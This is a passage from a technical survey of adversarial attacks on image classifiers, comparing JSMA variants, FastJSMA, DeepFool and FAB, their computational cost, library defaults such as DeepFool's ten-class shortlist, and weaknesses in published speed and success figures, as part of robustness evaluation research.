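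The evidence on which version works better is mixed. Carlini and Wagner used random targets and found that the probability version changed fewer inputs on MNIST (45 against 56) but almost twice as many on CIFAR-10 (110 against 58). Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, counted only the easiest target for each image and found that the probability version changed far fewer inputs on both MNIST (17.9 against 52.0) and CIFAR-10 (15.5 against 42.2). The two teams also used different networks.

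The probability version of JSMA can fail when a network's logits are so large that the probabilities round to 0 or 1 and their gradients to zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, has this effect. Against it, the probability version in Wiyatno and Xu's tests succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the logit version succeeded on all of them. An attacker can probably avoid the vanishing gradients by differentiating the logarithm of the target's probability. The gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so it ranks the inputs in the same order but does not vanish when the probability is tiny. PGD follows this same gradient in a targeted attack, so the probability version of JSMA is close to a PGD attack that changes two inputs per step.

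The logit version has its own weakness: it can reject an input that would help the target class. In the three-class example from the first section, with C as the target, C's row is (0.0, 2.2) and the rows of A and B add up to (4.5, 0.4). Raising the second input by 1.67 would bring C level with A, because C's logit rises by 2.2 per unit and A's by 0.4. But JSMA rejects this input because the sum of the other logits rises, and it rejects the pair of inputs for the same reason. The probability version accepts the second input.

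The classifier's decision depends on the differences between logits, whereas JSMA uses a total over the competing classes. If all logits share a component that rises with some input, that component does not affect the decision, but it enters b once for every competing class, or 999 times on ImageNet. The logit version may therefore become less reliable as the number of classes grows, depending on how far the logits of a given network move together.

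The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox leaves out the other classes and picks inputs directly from the target's gradient, as the GitHub user HIT1180300227 noticed in *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*. A maintainer agreed and suggested that the other classes' contribution might often be small. The user reported that the attack still cut an intrusion detector's accuracy from 90% to 20%. If a classifier returns probabilities, the omission makes no difference, since b is then −a.

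### Weighted and maximal versions

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, object that JSMA treats all competing classes alike. They give the example of an attack targeting class 2 on an image with probabilities of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for the rest. Lowering the classes already at 0 gains nothing, yet each of their gradients has the same weight in b as the gradient of class 1. On ImageNet, the class that the target has to overtake would supply only one of the 999 rows in the sum.

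Their weighted JSMA multiplies each competing row by the probability of its class:

b_i = the sum over all classes k other than t of p_k · (entry i of row k)

This is another weighted sum of rows, so weighted JSMA also needs two backward passes per step, one for the target's row and one with the probabilities as weights. Combey and colleagues derive the weights from the gradient of the logarithm of the target's probability, which combines the target's row with this same sum. One backward pass would return that gradient, but weighted JSMA multiplies the two parts, so it needs them separately.

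On CIFAR-10 test images, with at most 3.7% of the inputs changed, the weights raised the success rate from 84.9% to 95.0% and cut the average number of changed inputs from 46 to 39. A further variant, Taylor JSMA, also takes account of how far each input can still rise, and reached 97.0%. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with weighted JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference in time mainly to the number of steps. They concede that their attacks, like JSMA, do not scale to large datasets, and they blame the number of input values, as Papernot and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner had done.

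The untargeted JSMA that Wiyatno and Xu proposed doesn't need the full Jacobian either. It looks for inputs that lower the current class's output and raise the sum of the others, so it needs only the current class's row and the sum of the remaining rows. Their maximal JSMA tries every class as a target at each step, tries both raising and lowering the inputs, and takes the best pair of inputs overall. It therefore needs every row separately, which means computing the full Jacobian.

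The extra rows did not help much in Wiyatno and Xu's experiments. When the attacks used probabilities on networks without an effective defence, maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 inputs on MNIST, compared with 18.8 for the untargeted version that raises inputs. The figures were 18.8 and 18.9 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and the maximal version was slightly worse on CIFAR-10, at 19.1 against 18.6. All three datasets have only ten classes. Combey and colleagues compared weighted forms of the two attacks on traffic signs with 43 classes and found a clearer gain. The maximal form raised success from 95.3% to 99.4% and changed 15.5 inputs instead of 17.6, but took 6,302 seconds instead of 760.

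### How FastJSMA works

In *FastJSMA* (ICCV 2025), Gao, Xu and colleagues try to make saliency maps practical on ImageNet. They attribute the difficulty to both the number of input values, d, and the number of classes, K, and give the complexity as O(d²K) for JSMA and O(d√K) for FastJSMA. FastJSMA is untargeted, but it uses individual competing classes to guide its search.

For a current class c and a competing class k, the attack first makes a copy of the classifier's K outputs. It subtracts 1 from the entry for c and adds √K to the entry for k. Gao and colleagues call the result a virtual label. The attack computes a loss between the actual outputs and this label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the suppression gradient. They do not specify the loss. If it is the squared error, the copied outputs cancel out, and the gradient is, up to a constant factor,

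(row c) − √K · (row k)

A second virtual label subtracts 1 from the entry for c and adds 1 to all the others. It gives the excitation gradient:

(row c) − (the sum of all other rows)

Moving the image against either gradient lowers the current class's score and raises the scores of others. Another loss would weight the rows of the Jacobian differently, but a single backward pass would still give their weighted sum.

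The attack then divides each gradient by the average size of its entries, multiplies the suppression gradient by K and adds the two. It discards inputs whose combined value falls below a threshold and changes the highest-ranked remaining inputs, up to a fixed number. This is not mathematically equivalent to JSMA's saliency computation, although Gao and colleagues say it is. JSMA multiplies two quantities and rejects an input if either has the wrong sign, while FastJSMA adds them, so a large value in one can outweigh a value with the wrong sign in the other.

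The names of the gradients are also misleading. On ImageNet, the suppression gradient gives the competing class about 32 times the weight of the current class, and the attack then gives this gradient 1,000 times the scale of the excitation gradient. FastJSMA therefore looks mostly for pixels that raise the output of one chosen competitor. If the outputs are probabilities, the excitation gradient is twice the current class's row of the Jacobian, so it carries no information about the other classes.

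FastJSMA uses the √K wrong classes with the highest scores as competitors, which means 32 classes on ImageNet. It tries them one after another, in effect running a targeted attack on each candidate class, and stops as soon as the classifier predicts any wrong class. If all of them fail, it makes a last attempt without a competitor.

### FastJSMA's results

Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K. Each attack could change up to 8 pixels of a CIFAR image, about 0.78% of the total, or 196 pixels of an ImageNet image. The ImageNet limit is 0.39% of the 50,176 pixels, half the CIFAR percentage, although they describe both limits as about 0.78%. Their comparison uses the untargeted version of JSMA.

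| Dataset | Attack | Success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8.6 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 0.75 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | JSMA | 43.87% | 61.2 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51.1 ms |
| ImageNet-1K | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7.9 ms |
| ImageNet-1K | JSMA and weighted JSMA | out of memory | – |

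FastJSMA matched JSMA's success rate on both CIFAR datasets, taking 2.9% of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA succeeded more often than either but was nearly as slow as JSMA. On ImageNet, changing as many pixels as FastJSMA did, but at random, succeeded for only 3% of images, so FastJSMA's choice of pixels matters.

The 54.89% success rate is a weak measure of robustness, though. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested and changed 48 pixels on average when any wrong class counted as a success. They attacked a different network, and their attack is far slower, but an attack that succeeds on 55% of images with 196 pixels probably misses many vulnerable ones.

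Gao and colleagues do not say which array exhausted the memory in the older attacks. If their code stores all pair scores, as the two public libraries do, a single image was enough to exhaust it, since one array of scores needs 91 GB. The Jacobian alone would fill 24 GB only with a batch of about 40 images. Either way, the failure was due to the implementation, because a program can compute the same saliency scores with two image-sized gradients and search the pairs in blocks.

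### Checking the speed claims

Once the Jacobian is finished, computing every input's sum over the classes takes about d·K operations, and searching the pairs of inputs takes about d². The total is O(dK + d²) rather than O(d²K), because an input's sum is the same in every pair and the attack doesn't have to go through all K classes again for each one.

Gao and colleagues derive O(d√K) for FastJSMA from the statement that the attack performs only two gradient calculations, which is true of a single attempt. If the attack fails on an ImageNet image with all 32 competitors and again in the last attempt, which uses no competitor, it needs 33 suppression gradients. The excitation gradient does not depend on the competitor, so the attack can reuse it, for a total of 34 backward passes. If the code recomputes it each time, the total is 66.

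The table below compares the number of backward passes for one image under the limits of these experiments. JSMA changes two pixels per step, so it takes 4 steps on CIFAR and 98 on ImageNet. The FastJSMA figures are for images on which every attempt fails, and the lower figure in each range assumes that the attack reuses the excitation gradient.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
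| JSMA with the full Jacobian | 40 | 400 | 98,000 |
| JSMA with two backward passes per step | 8 | 8 | 196 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| FastJSMA | 11–20 | 12–22 | 34–66 |

On the CIFAR datasets, an efficient implementation of JSMA would need fewer backward passes than FastJSMA does on the images that resist it. Much of the reported speed-up therefore comes from comparing FastJSMA with an inefficient JSMA. On ImageNet, FastJSMA keeps an advantage of three to six times over a JSMA that uses two backward passes per step, because FastJSMA doesn't recompute its gradients as the image changes. The reported timings support this reading. Raising the number of changed pixels from 2 to 50 on CIFAR-10 lengthened the attack only from 0.32 to 0.41 milliseconds, which would hardly be possible if FastJSMA computed new gradients for each pixel.

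JSMA's times also allow a rough estimate of how much of its time goes to computing separate class gradients. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but images of the same size, and JSMA's time rises from 11.8 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 to 61.2 on CIFAR-100. A straight line through these two points gives 0.55 milliseconds per class plus a fixed 6.3 milliseconds. On this estimate, the class gradients took about half of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and nine tenths on CIFAR-100. With two passes per step, JSMA would take about 7.4 milliseconds on either dataset, still 10 to 22 times as long as FastJSMA. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent on the pair search, which the sorting shortcut would reduce and using probabilities would eliminate.

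FastJSMA's measured times do not follow its formula. Going from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet multiplies the number of input values by 49 and the square root of the number of classes by about 3.2, so the formula predicts that the attack will take about 155 times as long, but it took only about 10 times as long. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the time more than doubled, even though the images are the same size and the attack made at most ten attempts per image on both datasets.

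Raising the limit from one competitor to ten on CIFAR-10 increased the time only from 0.314 to 0.417 milliseconds. This increase is surprisingly small, because all attempts failed on more than half of the images, so the average amount of work should have at least doubled. Something other than the gradients may account for most of the measured time, or the code may run several attempts together. The 0.417 milliseconds also differs from the main result of 0.339 milliseconds, although the settings appear to be the same.

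This uncertainty matters for the ablation study, in which Gao and colleagues removed one gradient at a time on CIFAR-10. The complete attack took 0.339 milliseconds, the excitation gradient alone 0.432 and the suppression gradient alone 0.443. The complete attack computes both gradients, so it should not be faster than an attack that computes only one. It succeeds more often and so stops earlier on more images, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap is about as large as the difference between the two times for the complete attack, so it may be noise.

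In the same study, the complete attack succeeded 43.98% of the time, suppression alone 35.75% and excitation alone 30.66%. Gao and colleagues conclude that lowering the current class matters more than raising the others. The formulas do not support this, because on CIFAR-10 the suppression gradient gives the competitor about three times the weight of the current class. A better explanation is that pushing towards one competitor works better than pushing towards all competitors at once. It is still unclear why the excitation gradient adds eight percentage points when its scale is only a tenth of the suppression gradient's.

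The abstract that Gao and colleagues posted on the conference website gives different figures again. It puts FastJSMA's time on CIFAR-100 at 1.8% of JSMA's, where the paper has 1.2%. It also reports "98.4% relative efficiency" in attack success, whereas in the paper FastJSMA's success on the CIFAR datasets is slightly above JSMA's. The abstract may describe an earlier round of experiments. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on FastJSMA being much faster than the JSMA code it was compared with, but the exact speedup factors deserve little trust.

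### What the square-root rule leaves out

Gao and colleagues justify the square root as a balance between speed and thoroughness. They tested the number of competitors in detail only on CIFAR-10, where success rose from 35.2% with one competitor to 44.7% with ten, and most of the gain came from the first four. This fits the rule reasonably well, since the square root of ten is about three. But in their main CIFAR-10 experiment they did not follow the rule and allowed ten attempts, enough to cover all nine wrong classes.

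On ImageNet, the rule leaves out 967 of the 999 wrong classes, and Gao and colleagues do not report how many more images the attack would succeed on if it tried 100 of them or all 999. Each additional class takes at least one more backward pass and a forward pass to check the result, so it would have been practical to try all 999 on a sample of the images where the attack failed.

The rule also ranks competitors only by score, although the easiest class to reach may be a lower-ranked one if changing a few pixels raises its logit quickly. The two successful targets from the first section ranked 18th and 52nd, so a shortlist of 32 would have included only one of them. Those attacks had an l-infinity limit, so the ranks may differ for sparse changes.

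## DeepFool and the ten-class shortlist

FastJSMA tries only the competing classes with the highest scores. Most public code for DeepFool, a much older minimum-norm attack, takes a similar shortcut. The algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published compares the distances to all competing classes, but most implementations compare only nine by default.

### One iteration of the attack

Let c be the class that the classifier gives the original image. At the current image x_i, DeepFool computes the logit gap g_k between c and every other class k, and the gradient w_k of that gap. It picks the class with the smallest linearised distance, g_k / ‖w_k‖₂, and steps to the point where the linear estimate puts that class's boundary:

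x_(i+1) = x_i − (g_k / ‖w_k‖₂²) · w_k

A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the attack recomputes every gap and gradient at the new image and repeats the step until the label changes. The nearest class may differ from one iteration to the next. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding a point where the gap is zero.

The steps tend to end on the boundary instead of crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02. In the three-class example from the first section, the step (−0.8, 0.6) gives classes A and C equal scores, and lengthening it by 2% puts C ahead by 0.06.

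The l-infinity version works the same way, with the l-infinity distance and step from the first section.

DeepFool repeatedly takes the shortest step from its current point to a linearised class boundary, although the goal is the smallest total change from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest change. The FAB attack, covered in the next section, also uses linearised boundaries but accounts for the original image at each step.

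### The ImageNet results of 2016

The DeepFool paper, presented at a computer vision conference in 2016, claimed to give the first quantitative evaluation of robustness on ImageNet. It divided the l2 norm of the change to each image by the l2 norm of the image and averaged this ratio over the validation set. For comparison, it also tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient.

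| Network | DeepFool: relative change | DeepFool: time per image | Fast gradient sign: relative change | Fast gradient sign: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.0027 | 510 ms | 0.035 | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet | 0.0019 | 800 ms | 0.047 | 80 ms |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. The norm of its perturbations was about 1/370 of the image's norm on CaffeNet and 1/530 on GoogLeNet, which the paper rounds to a thousandth.

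The comparison with the fast gradient sign method favours DeepFool. That method changes every input value by the same amount, which suits an l-infinity limit but makes the l2 norm larger than necessary. It also used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two attacks in l-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes were only two to three times smaller. DeepFool also found slightly smaller changes than a slower attack that solves a series of optimisation problems, but the researchers ran that test only on the small datasets, so the ImageNet figures were not checked against a strong attack.

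The running times suggest that the ImageNet experiments did not examine all 1,000 classes. A forward pass through GoogLeNet takes about 1.5 billion multiplications and as many additions. The graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 750 Ti, can do at most about 1.4 trillion such operations per second, so a pass takes at least 2 milliseconds. A single iteration with a thousand backward passes would take over two seconds, but the whole attack took 0.8 seconds.

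A shortlist of ten classes fits the measured times well. If the fast gradient sign method's 80 milliseconds were split evenly between a forward and a backward pass, two iterations with ten backward passes each would take 800 milliseconds. The same calculation for CaffeNet gives 500 milliseconds, and the measured time was 510. The experiments almost certainly used a shortlist of about ten classes, although the paper does not mention one.

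### Ten classes by default

The original DeepFool code, released in MATLAB and Python, has such a shortlist. In the copy hosted by the GitHub account CausalLearning, the number of classes is a setting that defaults to 10, including the current class, which leaves nine competitors. The two ImageNet demonstrations, one with CaffeNet and the other with ResNet-34, keep the default.

The Python version sorts the logits of the original image once and keeps the ten classes with the highest values. Every later iteration uses the same ten classes, even if the order of the logits has changed. The code checks the prediction against all classes, so the attack can still succeed by accident with a class outside the ten.

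CleverHans forms its shortlist in three steps:

1. It applies TensorFlow's *top_k* function to the logits, which returns the ten highest values in descending order. The current class comes first.
2. It computes the gradient of each of these ten values with respect to the image.
3. It stacks the gradients into one array, with one dimension for the images in the batch, one for the ten candidates and the rest for the pixels.

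The attack then subtracts the first gradient in the stack from each of the other nine and compares the distances. CleverHans repeats the selection at every iteration, so a class that starts in eleventh place can enter the shortlist later. The original DeepFool Python code selects the shortlist only once, at the start, so it would leave that class out.

Several other libraries have the same default. The Foolbox documentation describes a small number of candidates as "usually sufficient and much faster", but gives no figures. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also computes ten class gradients, and DeepRobust closely follows the original Python code, including the fixed shortlist. Torchattacks has settings only for the number of steps and the overshoot, which suggests that it examines every class.

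| Implementation | Competitors examined by default on ImageNet-1K | Default overshoot | Maximum iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' Python code | 9 | 2% | 50 |
| CleverHans | 9 | 2% | 50 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 2% | 50 |
| DeepRobust | 9 | 2% | 50 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 9 | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Torchattacks | apparently all 999 | 2% | 50 |
| ARES | all 999 | 2% | 50 |

ARES, a library from Tsinghua University, computes a gradient for every class, and its documentation warns that DeepFool therefore suits only tasks with few classes. However, its loop over the classes mistakenly resets the best distance to infinity before each one. Every class then counts as the nearest so far, so the attack steps towards the last class in the list, which is toilet tissue in ImageNet-1K.

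The default shortlist of ten covers every class in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The number may come from such ten-class datasets, since DeepFool's MNIST demonstration sets it to ten explicitly. On ImageNet-1K, the same default leaves out 990 of the 999 wrong classes, and the attack's output doesn't indicate this.

### Passes and memory

Each iteration takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each class examined. The memory figures below are for code that stacks the gradients in 32-bit format, as CleverHans does, and exclude the network's activations.

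| Per iteration, 224 by 224 images | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Stacked gradients, one image | 6 MB | 602 MB |
| Stacked gradients, batch of 50 | 301 MB | 30 GB |

At 1,000 passes per second, two iterations take about 0.02 seconds per image with ten classes and 2 seconds with a thousand. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the totals are 18 minutes and 28 hours.

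Time is the only obstacle to examining all 1,000 classes. DeepFool's own Python code already keeps only the nearest class's gradient as it goes through the list, so the shortlist isn't needed to save memory.

### When a class can be dropped safely

Suppose L is a number that none of the norms ‖w_k‖₂ exceeds at the current image, and D is the smallest linearised distance found so far. The distance to class k is g_k / ‖w_k‖₂, which is at least g_k / L. So if

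g_k > L · D

then class k is farther away than D, and the attack can drop it without computing its gradient.

The rule works best if the attack examines the classes in order of increasing gap, because it can then stop at the first class that the rule excludes. All later classes have gaps at least as large. Take L = 10 and a classifier with 1,000 classes:

| Class, in order of gap | Gap | Norm | Distance | Best distance so far, D | L · D |
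|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Second | 2.4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Third | 3.5 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 4.5 | not needed | at least 0.45 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

The fourth class has a gap of 4.5, above the threshold of 4.0, so the attack stops checking classes. It has computed three gradient differences instead of 999 and found the same class that the full loop would have chosen. If the attack applies the rule again at every iteration, its final result is the same as the full algorithm's.

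By the same rule, a fixed shortlist of ten classes is enough in a given iteration if the eleventh-highest logit is more than L · D below the current class's logit, where D is the smallest distance among the nine competitors examined. In the example, L · D is 4.

The shortlist is more likely to include the nearest class when a few classes stand out from the rest. But ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred dog breeds, and for a photograph of a dog, many more than nine of them may have similar logits. The order of the logits is then a poor guide to which breed is nearest, and the shortlist leaves out breeds almost arbitrarily.

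A bound that holds only at the current image guarantees the same choice as the full loop, but that choice still rests on a linear estimate. The guarantee is stronger if L bounds the norms everywhere within distance D of the image. The gap can then fall by at most L per unit of distance, so no change of length D or less can bring class k level with the current class, however curved the boundary is.

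For l-infinity attacks, L must bound the l1 norms instead. Multiplying an l2 bound by the square root of d, about 388 for an ImageNet image, gives a valid l1 bound, but it is loose if the gradients are concentrated on a few pixels.

### Why the bound is rarely known

The smallest valid L at an image is the largest of the 999 norms, and finding it exactly requires computing the gradients that the rule is meant to avoid. Some bounds on L take less computation but are usually too loose to exclude any classes. For example, one can bound how much each layer amplifies a small change and multiply these bounds together. For a network of 50 layers that each at most double a change, the product is about 10^15, and no logit gap comes near a threshold that large.

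Even a modest overestimate of L weakens the rule. If L were 100 in the example, the threshold would be 40 instead of 4, which may be larger than the whole range of the logits.

Some networks are designed to have a known bound. If a network's layers guarantee that the logit vector never changes by more than the image does, both measured in l2, then the gradient of any logit gap has a norm of at most √2. If the best distance is 0.5, an attack on such a network can drop every class with a logit gap above 0.71. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have no such guarantee.

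For other networks, the linear last layer gives a more useful bound. As the section on computing the Jacobian showed, w_k = (v_c − v_k) · H, where v_k holds the last layer's weights for class k and H is the Jacobian of the features. It follows that

‖w_k‖₂ ≤ ‖v_c − v_k‖₂ · s

where s is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. The weights are available without any passes, so each class gets its own bound once s is known. A program can estimate s by power iteration, which repeatedly sends a vector through H and back. Twenty rounds take 20 forward-mode and 20 backward passes. The estimate approaches s from below, so it doesn't strictly guarantee that the excluded classes are farther away, and the bound is loose for classes whose weights do not line up with the direction that H stretches most.

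An evaluator could also compute all the norms for a sample of images and use the largest one as L. That would probably be good enough for choosing a shortlist's length, but an image outside the sample could have a larger norm.

### How much the shortlist changes the result

A shortlist can only lengthen the smallest distance found in a single iteration, so it usually leads to a larger final perturbation and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. There can be exceptions because DeepFool is greedy, and choosing a nearer class at the first step may lead to a longer path overall.

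Neither the DeepFool paper nor Foolbox's documentation reports how the result varies with the number of classes. The examples in the first section, where the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd, show that lower-ranked classes can matter. But those examples came from a fixed-budget l-infinity attack on two images selected because AutoAttack had failed on them, so they are weak evidence of how often DeepFool misses a nearer class.

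The effect of shortlist length could be tested directly by running the same code with 10, 50 and 1,000 classes. This would show how much the average norm falls and on how many images the longer shortlists help. For 1,000 ImageNet images with two iterations each, the full 1,000-class loop takes about two million passes, or only 33 minutes at 1,000 passes per second.

Comparing the results of different libraries would not isolate the effect of the shortlist, because a difference in overshoot could hide or exaggerate it. The overshoot in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is so small that its final changes could be about 2% shorter than those of the other libraries even if every step were the same.

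The effect matters most when it differs between the networks under comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that an imprecise attack can give misleading results. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples and measured its robustness with DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and did not show an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool revealed. A shortlist could cause a similar error if one network's nearest classes tend to have high logits and another's do not.

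### DeepFool in recent research

In *Revisiting DeepFool*, Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) improved on DeepFool with a family of successors, because they considered existing l2 attacks either too slow or not accurate enough. The original is still in use. *QShield* (2026), which proposes a defence based on quantum circuits, describes DeepFool as a valuable tool for measuring how small a change can fool a classifier. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) adapts it to a detector of false signals in vehicle networks, using clipped gradients and shorter steps. That detector has only two classes, so the attack has only one other class to consider.

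*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses DeepFool to push data points towards the decision boundary. Its printed version of the algorithm loops over all classes, but it uses a classifier that returns probabilities. The instructions in the DeepFool authors' release are to remove the final conversion to probabilities because it can cause numerical instability.

The conversion can also change which class looks nearest. In the three-class example, the true distances are 2 for B and 1 for C. Applying the same formula to the probabilities gives estimates of 2.3 for B and 3.4 for C, so DeepFool would step towards the wrong class even though it examined both. The estimates are wrong because probabilities respond to changes in the image much less linearly than these logits do, although the boundaries are in the same place. Examining every class therefore helps little if the attack uses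 probabilities instead of logits.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes an image already identified as adversarial and attacks it again to try to recover the correct label. One version of the method uses DeepFool and estimates the boundaries of all classes. A shortlist could omit the correct class, and the second attack could then not aim at it. This omission is unlikely if the first attack was a minimum-norm attack, because the image then lies just across the boundary from its original class, whose logit is probably the second highest. A fixed-budget attack may have pushed the image much further, and the correct class may then rank well below tenth.

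## FAB and its targeted version

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and nothing in its steps keeps the result close to the original image. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein uses the same linearised boundaries but continues after the label first changes, to look for smaller changes to the image. It usually runs for 100 iterations, while DeepFool needs two or three, and its standard version compares all competing classes at every iteration. A large K therefore slows FAB down far more than DeepFool. Croce and Hein proposed a targeted version for such cases, which pushes the image towards one class at a time.

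### The steps of the attack

FAB can minimise the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm of the change to the input. Like DeepFool, it begins each iteration by finding the class whose linearised boundary is closest. This linearised boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a plane.

DeepFool steps to the hyperplane and then clips any pixel values outside the permitted range, which can leave the result short of the boundary. FAB looks for the nearest point on the hyperplane that is also a valid image. In the three-class example from the first section, the shortest step to class C is (−0.8, 0.6). If the second input can rise by only 0.3, clipping gives (−0.8, 0.3), which leaves a logit gap of 0.54. FAB's projection compensates by moving the first input further. Its step, (−1.025, 0.3), reaches the boundary and has length 1.07.

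Finding this point takes about as long as sorting d numbers. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves to the valid image closest to the hyperplane. FAB does not use the pixel range when it chooses the class, so the class with the smallest linearised distance may not be the closest once the pixel limits are applied.

FAB also projects the original image onto the same hyperplane, and its next image is a weighted average of the two projections:

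x_(i+1) = (1 − α) · (projection of the current image) + α · (projection of the original image)

The original image's projection gets weight α = a / (a + b), where a is the current image's distance to the hyperplane and b is the original's. Most of the experiments cap α at 0.1. The weighted average of the two projections still lies on the hyperplane but is closer to the original image than the current image's projection is. The weight is small when the current image is near the boundary, because the linear estimate is most reliable around the current image and may be poor around the original. FAB also lengthens both projection steps, usually by 5%, to make sure they cross the boundary.

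When the new image has a different label, FAB stores it if it is the closest success so far, then takes a backward step 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there.

A two-dimensional example shows how these steps shrink the change. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line one unit to the right of the original image, and the attack has reached it 0.8 units above the boundary's closest point to the image, at a distance of 1.28. Ignoring the 5% overshoot, ten rounds of backward steps and biased projections reduce the height to 0.11 and the distance to 1.006. With α fixed at zero, the backward steps alone reduce them to 0.28 and 1.04.

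After the last iteration, FAB searches the straight line between the original image and the best adversarial image for a closer adversarial image. It estimates where the logit gap reaches zero on that line and checks the label there, then repeats this twice, for a total of three forward passes. FAB can also run several times from random starting points. Each new run starts half as far from the original as the best adversarial image found so far.

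### What each step adds

Croce and Hein compared DeepFool with several partial versions of FAB on an MNIST network trained on l-infinity adversarial examples. Adding the bias towards the original image, without the backward step, improved on DeepFool. Among the versions with the backward step, those with the bias did better than those without it, both with a single run and with 100 runs. Croce and Hein conclude that every addition helps.

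The comparison does not isolate every step. The version without the backward step differs from DeepFool in both its exact projection and its bias, and no version leaves out only the final search. The test also covers only one network, on which FAB did relatively badly. The table gives that network's robust accuracy in percent at the three largest l-infinity limits. DAA, the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, is a fixed-budget attack.

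| Limit | DeepFool | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs | DAA, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.9 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| 0.325 | 92.5 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 81.3 | 64.2 |
| 0.35 | 89.8 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 11.7 |

FAB is much stronger than DeepFool here, especially with many runs, but at a perturbation limit of 0.325 it missed successful perturbations for at least 17% of the images.

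FAB's gain over DeepFool was steadier on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's changes were about a third larger than FAB's on average, in both l2 and l-infinity and for all three networks. Croce and Hein used Foolbox's DeepFool, whose default ten-class shortlist (see the previous section) covers every class of CIFAR-10, so the shortlist does not explain this difference.

### Results on small and large images

The main experiments used three networks per dataset: one with ordinary training, one trained on l-infinity adversarial examples and one trained on l2 adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the three networks and five perturbation limits for each. For l1, SparseFool, an attack designed to change few pixels, replaces DeepFool.

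| Norm | Attack | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | DeepFool | 58.8 | 35.6 |
| l-infinity | PGD | 46.1 | 26.9 |
| l-infinity | FAB | 45.5 | 27.8 |
| l2 | DeepFool | 56.1 | 45.7 |
| l2 | PGD | 44.9 | 31.8 |
| l2 | FAB | 35.6 | 33.2 |
| l1 | SparseFool | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| l1 | PGD | 49.5 | 40.6 |
| l1 | FAB | 29.5 | 38.1 |

PGD and FAB had 100 runs each on the small images. On Restricted ImageNet they had ten, or five in l1.

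Much of FAB's lead over PGD on the small images comes from the MNIST network used in the ablation, on which PGD almost completely failed in l1 and l2. Without that network, the l2 averages are 39.6 for FAB and 43.0 for PGD, and FAB's l1 lead over the best competing attack, EAD, shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.5.

One advantage of FAB is that multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect it. The constant scales both the logit gap and the gradient norm, so it cancels out of the linearised distance. Such scaling can weaken PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Against one CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, PGD left a robust accuracy of 90.2% at the 8/255 limit. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, which does not change the predicted labels, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB left 0.3% on the unmodified network.

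On the large images, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in l-infinity and l2 but weaker in l1. For the network trained on l-infinity examples, robust accuracy at the 4/255 limit was 53.0% under DeepFool, 47.4% under FAB and 45.4% under PGD.

### Why Restricted ImageNet does not test a large K

Restricted ImageNet keeps only some of the ImageNet classes and merges them into a few broad groups, which serve as its classes. Croce and Hein cite *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) as its source. That paper's text gives the number of groups as eight, but its table lists nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) has the same table and gives the number as nine. The groups cover 203 of the thousand original classes, including 118 in the dog group.

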